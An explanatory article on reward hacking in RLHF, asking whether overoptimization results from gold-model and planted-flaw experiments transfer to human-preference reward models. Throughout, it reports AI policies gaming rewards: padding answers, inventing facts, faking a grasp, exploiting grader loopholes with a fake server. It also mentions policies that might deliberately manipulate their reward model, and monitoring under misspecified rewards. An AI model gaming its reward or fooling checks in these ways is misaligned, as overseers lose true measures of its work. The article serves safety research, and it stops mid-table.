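# Do Reward-Hacking Results from Toy Language-Model Experiments Carry Over to Real Human-Preference Reward Models?

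## Reward models, reward hacking and what a toy result could predict

In machine learning, reward hacking occurs when a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. It is a persistent problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers collect people's judgements of a language model's answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model makes errors, and training pushes the language model towards answers that score well because of them. Researchers have proposed many remedies. Testing a remedy on people is slow and expensive, so they often try it first on a small model with an artificial reward, whose errors they planted or can measure exactly. How far such a toy result carries over to a reward model trained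 on human choices depends partly on what researchers use the result to predict.

### From choices to a score

A company that wants a helpful chatbot might start with a language model that can already follow instructions. The model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a paid rater picks the better one. The company then uses these choices to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and one answer and outputs a single number. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes the usual construction, in which developers add a small output layer to a language model to turn its final internal state into that number.

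The raters supplied winners and losers, and no numbers. To get from one to the other, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model of preference. It gives every answer a hidden strength, and the probability that a rater picks answer i over answer j is i's share of their combined strength. With each strength written as the exponential of a score r, this becomes

P(i beats j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

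Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point should win 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by two points should win 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average over all pairs of the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). This loss is 0.31 for a pair the network ranks correctly by one point and 1.31 for a pair it ranks wrongly by one point.

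The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, so a reward of 3.2 has no meaning by itself, and comparing the scores of two reward models requires putting them on a common scale first. The formula also gives each answer a single score, whoever is judging. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute part of the trouble with RLHF to compressing diverse, context-dependent values into one number in this way.

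### Optimizing against the score

The policy is the language model that developers train or sample from, and the reference policy is the same model before optimization. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. The cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps. Most implementations also subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so that training maximizes

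average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log (P(y) / Q(y)).

The sum runs over all possible answers y. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when the new policy often produces answers that the reference policy almost never produced. Developers estimate it by sampling answers from the new policy and averaging the difference in log-probability under the two models. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

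This penalized objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If one answer scores a point higher than another, its odds over the other are multiplied by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The increase is the same whether the answer is actually better or the reward model overrates it by a point.

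Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's weights alone. The chatbot draws n answers from the reference policy, the reward model scores all of them, and the user sees only the top one. Researchers usually put this on the KL scale with the formula

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Four samples come to 0.64 nats, sixteen to 1.84, and a thousand to about 5.9. Because the growth is logarithmic, going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 adds only about four nats.

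Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, although much of the literature had treated it as an equality. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which is better. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats. The formula is accurate when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws. That is a fair assumption for a chatbot writing paragraphs but a poor one for a toy task with a handful of possible outputs, so a comparison that uses the formula for both can be wrong regardless of how human preferences differ from the toy reward.

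Optimization pressure is how hard someone pushes to raise the score. One can measure it in training steps, samples, nats of KL divergence or reward gained, but these measures do not convert into one another. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, and they advise against using KL to compare the two. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without raising the score. The two methods looked more alike when Gao et al. measured pressure by the score gained.

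### When the score and the quality part

The true objective is what the company wants from its chatbot, whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy reward is the number the company optimizes instead. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true objective. Suppose that raters tended to pick the more thorough of two answers, and that thorough answers were usually longer. The reward model may then reward length itself, and the policy learns to pad its answers, even to a simple question about boiling an egg. In a cruder exploit that Lambert mentions, policies repeat rare tokens because an accident of reward-model training made those tokens raise the score.

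Overoptimization is the stage at which further optimization of the proxy lowers the true objective. Lambert writes that the true objective will "get better, then get worse". He distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized chatbot may earn high rewards on prompts it never saw in training but still give worse answers, because the reward measures something slightly different from quality.

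Formal definitions of reward hacking differ, and the choice of definition affects what counts as a successful remedy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the term only when a policy's true reward falls below that of the policy it started from. Suppose the chatbot's quality score is 50 before training, reaches 60 halfway through and ends at 55. The chatbot has overoptimized, since its score fell five points from its peak, but it has not hacked its reward under this definition, since 55 is still above 50. A remedy that raises the final score to 59 is a clear success if the experimenter measures the decline from the peak, but makes no difference if the experimenter counts only runs that end below their starting score.

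Any reward other than the true objective is probably unsafe under some kind of optimization. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. The paper proves that, over all stochastic policies, two reward functions can meet this condition only if one of them is constant, which makes it useless as a training signal. Real training reaches only some of those policies, so the theorem does not mean that every proxy will fail in practice, but it does suggest looking for methods that reduce hacking over a useful range of optimization pressure.

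A mitigation is a change developers make to the reward, the training or the sampling to reduce reward hacking. They might subtract points for length, raise β, or average the scores of several reward models. To learn whether the change had any effect, they need a control arm, which is the same training or sampling without the mitigation.

### Why researchers build the reward themselves

The company could in principle bring its raters back every hundred steps to check whether the answers are still improving, but the expense makes this difficult. Distinguishing a 52% win rate from an even split with ordinary statistical confidence takes roughly 2,500 comparisons. Testing one mitigation at one model size, with ten checkpoints, two arms and three repetitions of each run, would take sixty such measurements, or 150,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues give the same reason for avoiding human labels,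 noting that effects are small and that fitting a curve takes many measurements.

A synthetic reward removes the obstacle by giving researchers a true score for every answer. Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a fixed "gold" reward model, which labelled the training data and judged the result. Researchers can also deliberately add a flaw to a reward, such as a bonus for every heading, so that they know exactly how it departs from the objective they have set. In both designs, the true score takes a fraction of a second to compute and, unlike human judgements, is the same each time. Experimenters can therefore see the step at which overoptimization begins, change one setting and rerun the experiment.

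Using a gold model in place of people makes the experiment convenient but limits what it can show. A proxy trained on the gold model's labels approximates another network with a similar architecture and, often, similar training. Gao and colleagues warn that their synthetic setting might not transfer to the real world, and suggest that substantial correlation between reward models could be one reason. If the gold and proxy models share a weakness and a policy exploits it, the gold score will not show the damage.

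### Three gaps between a reward and what people want

Leo Gao, writing as leogao in a reply under the forum post that presented those results, separated three places where RLHF can go wrong.

The train-test gap is the difference between the reward model's training data and the answers it later scores. If the company's raters compared answers of 50 to 400 words and the optimized chatbot writes 900-word answers, the reward model is extrapolating. Optimization widens this gap because it moves the policy away from the kind of answer the raters saw.

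The data-RM gap is the difference between the preferences in the training labels and what the reward model learns from them. For example, raters may have favoured brevity on factual questions and detail on medical ones, but a small network trained on too few pairs may have learned only that detail is good.

The intent-data gap is the difference between the labels and what people want. For example, a rater with two minutes per pair might pick the confident answer without noticing that its dosage is wrong. A reward model that reproduced this rater's choices perfectly would repeat the mistake. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

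With a gold reward model, the first two gaps remain but the intent-data gap disappears, because the labels come from the same model that defines success. According to the forum post, the setup does not directly capture the mismatch between labels and human intent, which plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of specifying an objective that matches what people want. Researchers can plant a flaw to imitate any of the gaps, including this one, but only in a form they have thought of.

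Whether a mitigation's success will transfer therefore depends partly on which gap it addresses. Keeping the policy close to its reference addresses extrapolation, which occurs in gold-model experiments. Averaging five reward models can cancel errors that differ between models, but if all five learned from the same raters, who all missed the wrong dosage, averaging won't correct the error. Gao similarly writes that regularization, the family of techniques that favour simpler or more cautious solutions, probably helps a lot but fails when the simplest pattern in the training data is a bad one or when the data are broken.

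### Five predictions in one result

"The mitigation worked" can mean several different things about what will happen with a real reward model, which is trained on people's comparisons and has errors nobody designed. The table lists them for a company that has read about a toy experiment in which a length penalty worked.

| Prediction | The company's question | What an experiment has to compare |
|---|---|---|
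| Direction | Will the penalty improve our answers at all? | True objective with the penalty and in the control arm |
| Rank | Is it better than averaging several reward models? | Several mitigations under the same pressure |
| Size | How many more people will prefer the result? | The difference, in units that mean the same in both settings |
| Peak | How long can we train before quality falls? | Quality at many levels of pressure |
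| Cost | What do we give up? | Computing, labels, and quality lost where the reward was right |

A toy result can fail to predict even the direction of an effect, which is the least demanding of these claims. A length penalty helps when the reward model overrates length, but if the company's reward model overrates flattery, the penalty shortens the flattery and may also cut useful detail. The direction also depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. Gao and colleagues found that in their setup a KL penalty acted like stopping the training early, in that it did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance from the reference policy. Comparing runs at equal numbers of steps could therefore show a benefit that comparing them at equal KL distance would not, though Gao and colleagues add that their finding may be sensitive to training settings.

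The size of an effect is harder to carry over than its direction or the ranking of methods because size depends on the units. A gain of 0.3 on a gold model's scale implies a particular gain in human preference only if the model's scores translate correctly into the share of people who would choose each answer. Rankings don't depend on the units, but they can change with more optimization, since a method that leads early may fall behind later. The point where true reward peaks matters most to a developer who cannot see the true objective and must decide in advance when to stop. That point depends on the optimization method, so a peak at six nats under best-of-n doesn't show where a reinforcement-learning run should end. The extra computation a mitigation needs is easy to predict, since five reward models need about five times the scoring of one, whoever supplied the labels. The quality it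 sacrifices is harder to predict. A length penalty doesn't lower quality in a toy experiment where extra length is worthless by design, but it may do so for real users, because some long answers are good.

These predictions diverged in an experiment that used both planted and real changes. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retrained copies of a reward model to raise or lower its scores for headings and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources by chosen amounts. Before running any reinforcement learning on their 1.7-billion-parameter policies, they forecast how the policies would respond. They based the forecast on the covariance, across several answers to the same prompt, between a feature such as headings and the change in reward caused by the edit. If the answers with more headings are also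 the ones whose reward the edit raises, headings should become more common, in proportion to that covariance.

The forecasts worked well for the amount of each feature. All 20 changes whose predicted direction was the same for every starting policy went the predicted way, and the forecasts accounted for 82% of the standardized change after 200 steps. Following a rule they had set beforehand, the researchers excluded two of the eight planted edits from these figures because answer length ran out of control. When they applied the coefficient fitted on the planted edits, unchanged, to three real upgrades of the reward model, it still explained 66% of the change.

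The researchers also ranked the edits by their effect on the gap between the proxy reward and a gold reward. Over the first 30 steps, the forecast ranking closely matched the observed one, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the ranking of the planted edits had reversed, while that of the real upgrades had not changed. A developer who chose among the planted edits after a short run could therefore have picked one of the worst. Because the real upgrades were steadier, a toy experiment can also make a method look more fragile than it would be in use. The gold reward came from two stronger reward models, so human raters might have ranked the edits differently at either point.

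## Replacing human raters with a gold reward model

Gao and colleagues introduced the standard way to run an RLHF experiment without raters, using OpenAI's GPT-3 models. In most of their experiments, the starting policy had 1.2 billion parameters and had already learned to imitate human-written answers to a broad range of instructions. The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, so its scores were a learned approximation of human preferences.

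The procedure has four steps:

1. The starting policy writes two answers to the same prompt and the gold model scores both. The researchers mark the higher-scoring answer as preferred, however small the difference. They made 100,000 comparisons in this way and held back a tenth of them for testing.
2. They train proxy reward models on the other 90,000. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and their training data recorded which answer won but not by how much.
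3. They optimize the policy against one proxy at a time, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.
4. The gold model scores the optimized answers at many levels of optimization pressure.

To make the scores comparable, the researchers shifted them so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold score of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

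One of the prompts was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a 12-million-parameter proxy chose among ten answers, it picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among a hundred answers it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored 0.90 and the gold model scored −0.34. Among 30,000 answers it picked one about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts fluctuate like this, and a regular pattern appears only in the average over many prompts.

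### Two curves

On average, the gold score rose at first and then fell as optimization continued. Gao and colleagues described the rise and fall with two formulas, both written in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score is

R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it is

R = d(α − β log d).

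The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial gain in gold reward per unit of distance, and β controls how quickly those gains shrink and turn into losses. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they doubt it holds close to the starting policy.

Gao and colleagues trace the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Suppose that a proxy score is the gold score plus random noise, and that both follow a normal distribution. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. Each extra point of proxy score brings, on average,

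Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

points of gold score. If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real. Noise of this kind flattens the curve, but it can't make the curve turn down, because the fraction is always positive. To explain the fall, the researchers point mainly to extrapolation across the train-test gap, and they read β mostly as a measure of this second problem.

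### Where the curves peak

The peak is the point where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at

d = α / 2β, with a gold score of α² / 4β.

The gold score peaks at a distance of α/2β, which a figure caption in the paper wrongly gives as the maximum score. The score returns to its starting value at twice this distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large.

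For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak lies at

d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gold score of βd.

The coefficients in the following table are invented to show how the formulas behave. The second and fourth rows repeat the first and third with β raised by 20%.

| Method | α | β | d at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold score at the peak |
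|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.8 | 0.160 | 2.50 | 6.3 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-n | 0.8 | 0.192 | 2.08 | 4.3 | 0.83 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0.200 | 7.39 | 54.6 | 1.48 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0.240 | 4.48 | 20.1 | 1.08 |

In the first row, the gold score peaks at about 1,400 samples. It is already 0.79 at 16 samples and still 0.93 at 60,000, so most of the benefit comes early and the decline is slow. A developer would have to draw about 200 billion samples per prompt to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, since another thousand steps take no more compute than the last thousand.

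The table also shows that a stopping point would be hard to carry from one setting to another. A 20% difference in β moves the best-of-n peak from about 1,400 samples to about 210, and the reinforcement-learning peak from 55 nats to 20. The loss of quality is smaller than these shifts suggest, because the curves are fairly flat near the top. If a developer expected the curve in the third row but had the one in the fourth, training to 55 nats would give a gold score of 0.89, instead of the 1.08 reached at 20 nats.

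### Predicting the curve in advance

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This is better evidence than a close fit to existing data, since a researcher who tries enough formulas will eventually find one that fits. However, using sixty times as many samples moved the policy only about 30% further from its starting point, from a d of 2.4 to 3.2.

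They tested the reinforcement-learning formula by fitting it to the early part of each curve and checking how well it predicted the rest. This is a weaker check because they had already seen the later parts when they chose the formula.

The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, and their fits underestimated how high these scores would climb at larger distances. This is a practical problem because a developer who optimizes against a real reward model can see the proxy score at every step but usually cannot see the true one. The advance prediction also used the same gold model, prompts and policy throughout. It shows that the curve can be extended to more optimization in one setting, but does not establish whether human judgements would follow a curve of the same form.

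### Larger reward models and more data

With the policy and the amount of data fixed, the coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted proxies of every size, and only β changed. With both methods, β fell as the proxies grew, so larger proxies could be optimized further before the gold score began to fall. Gao and colleagues could use these trends to predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size.

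More training data also raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but α and β did not follow as clean a trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and going over the same data again barely helped. A reward model that always gives both answers an even chance has a loss of 0.693. After one pass through 2,000 comparisons the loss was 0.686, and after four passes it was 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons, which takes the same number of training steps, lowered it to 0.655. Larger proxies did not need much less data than smaller ones to pass the threshold, although the researchers note that this contradicts other results inside OpenAI and may be peculiar to their setup.

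Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for the missing rule about data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the number of samples at which best-of-n gave the highest gold score. With M comparisons, the height of this peak closely followed

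a + b√(log M),

where a and b are fitted constants. For the smallest proxy, this curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak height, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M without the square root did almost as well, at 99.0%, and the two were statistically indistinguishable at that size. With the larger proxies and clean labels, the square-root version fitted significantly better.

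This growth is very slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but increases √(log M) by only 40%. The formula also fits from 600 comparisons upwards, well below the threshold of 2,000 in the earlier experiments. That threshold may therefore be due more to the older models than to preference data in general.

Aouad and colleagues derived the formula from a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers, and a policy that learns about quality only from those comparisons can do no better on average than to find the best answer among them. The average quality of the best of many normal draws grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number. The KL divergence K sets a second limit, because a policy that stays close to its reference can't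 concentrate on a few excellent answers. Together, the two limits give

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. According to this model, the KL divergence a developer allows should grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A tighter limit wastes information in the labels, and a looser one risks optimizing for the proxy's mistakes.

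The proof does not require the labels to come from a network, so the same ceiling should apply to human comparisons wherever quality is roughly normal. Gains should also grow no faster than d, the square root of K, whether people or a gold model judge the outputs. How far a real policy falls below the ceiling depends on the errors in its reward model, and the proof does not show that this shortfall is similar for gold-model and human labels.

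### What the gold model leaves out

Gao and colleagues list validating the synthetic setting as future work. They had seen visually similar results with WebGPT, a question-answering system, but their published experiments all used the InstructGPT setting.

The gold model is a network like its proxies, so it may share their weaknesses. The researchers name this correlation as a possible obstacle to transfer. The gold score can also differ slightly from human judgement, as the riddle shows. Most people would answer "a sponge", but the gold model scored the pothole slightly higher, so the experiment counts a change from sponge to pothole as an improvement.

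The gold labels are also perfectly consistent, whereas human raters agree with one another only about 60% to 75% of the time, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). The original experimenters tried drawing labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, found the results noisier, and went back to always marking the higher score as the winner. This consistency probably makes each gold label more useful than a human one. A two-way label that is never wrong can carry one bit of information, but one that is wrong at random a quarter of the time carries at most 0.19 bits. If a few thousand comparisons were enough in a gold-model experiment, a developer should therefore expect to need more from people, perhaps several times more.

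Besides the gap between human intent and preference data, the design leaves out policies that deliberately manipulate their reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do so, and they warn that their formulas may not hold for more capable systems.

Most of these omissions make the synthetic setting easier than the real one, but the size of the smallest proxies makes it harder. The smallest had 1/2,000 as many parameters as the gold model. A developer with a large budget would be unlikely to choose such a weak reward model, so the early collapse of the smallest proxies could exaggerate the danger for that developer.

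### How later experiments changed the recipe

Researchers were still using the procedure in October 2026, with different models and often with noisier labels. Coste and colleagues rebuilt it from openly available parts to test whether several reward models resist overoptimization better than one. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating human feedback, and their proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They reproduced the earlier results qualitatively, so the rise and fall of the gold score isn't peculiar to GPT-3. In some versions, they also reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters.

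Reversing labels at random is a crude imitation of human raters' errors, because it affects easy comparisons as often as close ones. Aouad and colleagues instead drew some of their labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which made reversals more likely in close comparisons. This changed 33.6% of their labels. The peak gold score still followed the formula, though a little less closely. Both methods add errors that tend to cancel out over many comparisons, unlike a preference for long answers that most raters share.

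Some later papers reuse the data as well as the method. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) reused the dataset published by Coste and colleagues, with 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the same gold model. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs, with and without the 25% noise. Reuse saves a lot of computing, since Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on high-end graphics processors to generate and score a set of almost that size. But agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because any quirks in how the shared gold model scores answers will affect both sets of results.

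One way to check for this is to change the gold model. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue that a small proxy imitating a large gold model resembles the real problem, in which a large reward model imitates even more complex human judgements. They tested a way of retraining the reward model as the policy changes. With an 8-billion-parameter gold model, the share of summaries that beat the reference summaries rose from 62.9% under ordinary reinforcement learning to 73.6% under their method. When they instead used GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, to label the training data and judge the results, the share rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The method therefore still helped, and by about as much, although the second test used a single run and the new judge was another language model.

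*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) averaged the scores of two 8-billion-parameter gold models built on different base models. The two models' scores correlated at 0.925, and they preferred the same answer in 91.4% of pairs. Language-model judges from two other families agreed with the averaged score on 85% to 87% of pairs. This agreement makes it less likely that the results depend on one model's quirks. However, both gold models belong to the same series, so some of their agreement may come from similar training.

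Under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the gold score levelled off in these experiments, whereas it had clearly fallen in the earlier ones. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score, but the gold score dropped by at most 0.1 standard deviations from its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the penalty, which Gao and colleagues had set to zero in most of their runs. A mitigation that works by preventing a late collapse would have little effect here.

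The same experiments show that the choice of proxy can change how policies hack the reward. Wang and colleagues trained one proxy from a Qwen model and another from a Llama model, using the same pool of gold-labelled comparisons, and adjusted the amount of data until both were about 80% accurate. Policies optimized against the Qwen proxy invented details about nonexistent laws, novels and companies in 97% to 100% of tests. Policies optimized against the Llama proxy did so in only 17% to 30%, but they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. A mitigation aimed at invented facts could therefore look essential in one toy experiment and nearly useless in another, even if both used the same gold model and equally accurate proxies.

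The choice of gold model can also favour one of the methods being compared. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one. The judge agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. The researchers used its labels to train two kinds of smaller judge, one that gives its verdict immediately and one that writes out its reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often, but policies trained with the immediate judges reached higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight comparisons.

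The gold judge gives immediate verdicts and was trained by the same method as the smaller immediate judges. All the models come from the Qwen3 family. The winning judges may therefore have favored some of the same qualities in stories as the gold judge, a correlation that could make a synthetic result misleading. Raychev and colleagues say that their main ranking depends on this learned judge and does not establish which policy people would prefer. When they repeated part of the comparison with a different learned judge, the result was inconclusive.

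## Rewards with a planted flaw or added noise

When a gold score falls, the experimenter knows that the policy exploited an error in the proxy but not which error. Some researchers therefore plant the error themselves. They choose a task whose result a program can check, change the reward in one known way, and count how often the trained model exploits the change.

### Rules that contradict the task

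In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) built three pairs of rewards. Each pair has a true reward for what the task requires and a flawed reward for something else.

- **Length:** The prompt asks for an answer within a word limit. The true reward pays for staying within the limit, and the flawed reward pays for exceeding it.
- **Judging:** The model scores two responses that human raters liked equally, one from Google's Gemini and one from Anthropic's Claude. The true reward is highest for an even split, and the flawed reward is highest for giving Gemini 0.9 and Claude 0.1.
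- **Coding:** The model writes a program, and the experimenters run ten tests on it. The true reward pays for passing all ten. The flawed reward pays for passing at least one and failing at least one.

The researchers trained three open-weight models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, on each flawed reward and, as a control, on the true reward. Under the flawed rewards, the models exceeded the word limit every time and favoured Gemini in at least 93% of cases, and 59% to 67% of their programs passed only some of the tests. The control models never exceeded the limit or favoured Gemini, but 11% to 15% of their programs also passed only some of the tests.

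These control failures matter because a partly failing program can be an exploit or an ordinary mistake, and without the control arm an experimenter would have counted all such programs as hacks. For the smallest model, the rate of apparent hacks was 67% under the flawed reward and 15% under the true one, so the flawed reward accounts for about (67 − 15)/67, or 78%, of them.

All three flawed rewards give the highest score to something the task forbids. In the length task, the flawed reward is exactly one minus the true reward, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. Optimizing the flawed reward therefore lowers the true reward from the first training step, and the best time to stop is before training starts. A reward model trained on human choices usually ranks most pairs correctly, and a useful mitigation has to correct its mistakes while keeping what it gets right. The length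 experiment can't test whether a mitigation keeps what is right, because the flawed reward gets nothing right.

Other designs use a reward that agrees with the goal much of the time. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted a set of small grid puzzles for language models. Each puzzle has a visible reward and a hidden score that measures what the designer wanted. In Boat Race, the player is meant to complete laps of a circuit but earns points for stepping onto arrow tiles. GPT-5-mini stepped on and off the same tile and had a hidden score of 12.7, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and scored 48.4.

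The prompts did not state the goal, so some of these failures may have come from misunderstanding it. Telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0. Çağatan and Zhao also trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters directly on the visible reward and reported that training widened the gap between the two scores.

Researchers can also use loopholes they find in existing tasks. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) audited the graders of twelve tasks in which an AI agent does machine-learning research. In one task, the agent must make a language-model server faster, but the grader measures only speed, so a fake server that returns made-up text can score extremely well. In another, the agent must predict the next frames of a video of moving digits. Most of each frame is black, so a nearly blank prediction can score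 better than one that shows the digits slightly out of place. These flaws arose by accident, so they resemble a developer's ordinary mistakes more closely than a reversed word limit does, and the experimenter still knows what each one is.

### A reward that fails only at its highest scores

Khalaf and colleagues planted a flaw that leaves most of the reward intact. They generated 60,000 answers to one summarization prompt and scored them with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model. This score served as the proxy reward and, for most answers, as the true reward too. For a chosen percentage of answers with the highest scores, they made the true reward fall as the proxy score rose.

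Suppose that the flaw affects the top 5%. Two answers chosen at random both come from the other 95% about 90% of the time, and the proxy ranks all of those pairs correctly. It would do well on an ordinary accuracy test. However, best-of-n searches for the highest scores, and the chance that its chosen answer falls in the flawed region is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

This is 19% for four samples, 56% for sixteen and 92% for fifty. In the experiment, the true reward rose and then fell as n increased. Khalaf and colleagues also tried a softer rule that picks one of the n answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked. With the top 5% flawed and around fifty or more samples, the best version of this rule earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. Tuning it required a set of true scores, which a developer would have to get from people or a trusted substitute.

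Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the average true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction once. The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose the true reward equals the proxy's percentile, from 0 to 1, for the bottom 95% of answers, 0 for the next 4.9%, and 1 for the top 0.1%. The average true reward is then 0.45 with one sample, 0.62 with five, 0.12 with fifty and 0.99 with five thousand, so it changes direction twice. The planted flaw produces a single peak because it has a single bad region. A real reward model could have several, and a tuning method that assumes one peak may then settle on the wrong number of samples.

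### Independent noise

The simplest error is random noise, which Gao and colleagues used to interpret their curves. Suppose the proxy is X + Z, where an answer's true reward X and the noise Z are independent and normally distributed. Each point of proxy gain then brings, on average, Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) points of true gain. This fraction is the covariance of X and the proxy divided by the variance of the proxy, which is the slope of the line that best predicts X from the proxy.

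With a variance of 1 for the true reward and 0.5 for the noise, the fraction is two-thirds. A proxy gain of 3, which takes roughly 85 samples under best-of-n, then brings an expected true gain of 2, and the other 1 is noise. If the noise had a variance of 10, the same proxy gain would bring an expected true gain of only 0.27. More noise shrinks the expected gain but never makes it negative.

A noisy proxy can therefore be safer to optimize than a more accurate one. When true quality has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.5, the noisy proxy picks the better of two random answers about 80% of the time, compared with at least 90% for the proxy whose top 5% is flawed. But optimizing the noisy proxy never lowers quality, while optimizing the flawed one leads to worse answers after a few dozen samples. Accuracy on random pairs misses this difference because it doesn't measure where the errors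 are.

The noise model is also a poor test of mitigations meant to prevent a decline, because stopping early or adding a KL penalty can only give up gains that more optimization would have delivered. Averaging five reward models with independent errors, however, would reduce the noise variance from 0.5 to 0.1 and raise the fraction of real gain from 67% to 91%. An experiment with this kind of noise would rank averaging above a KL penalty because of the type of error its designers chose.

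### Rare but enormous errors

The noise in the previous example follows a normal distribution, in which extreme values are so rare that they hardly affect the average. A heavy-tailed distribution has many more extreme values. Formally, its chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Wealth is heavy-tailed, for example, so one billionaire can change the average of a large group.

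Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed and the true reward is not, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. As the divergence approaches zero, the policy's true reward approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The proof applies to language models whose reward depends only on the finished text.

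Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy but occasionally produces an answer with an enormous error. Suppose that, under the reference policy, the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³ for any t above 1. The table below shows three policies that make large errors more common, each raising the average error, and with it the proxy reward, by about 3 points.

| Errors larger than | Chance under the reference policy | Chance under the new policy | KL divergence (nats) |
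|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 2% | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.2% | 0.027 |
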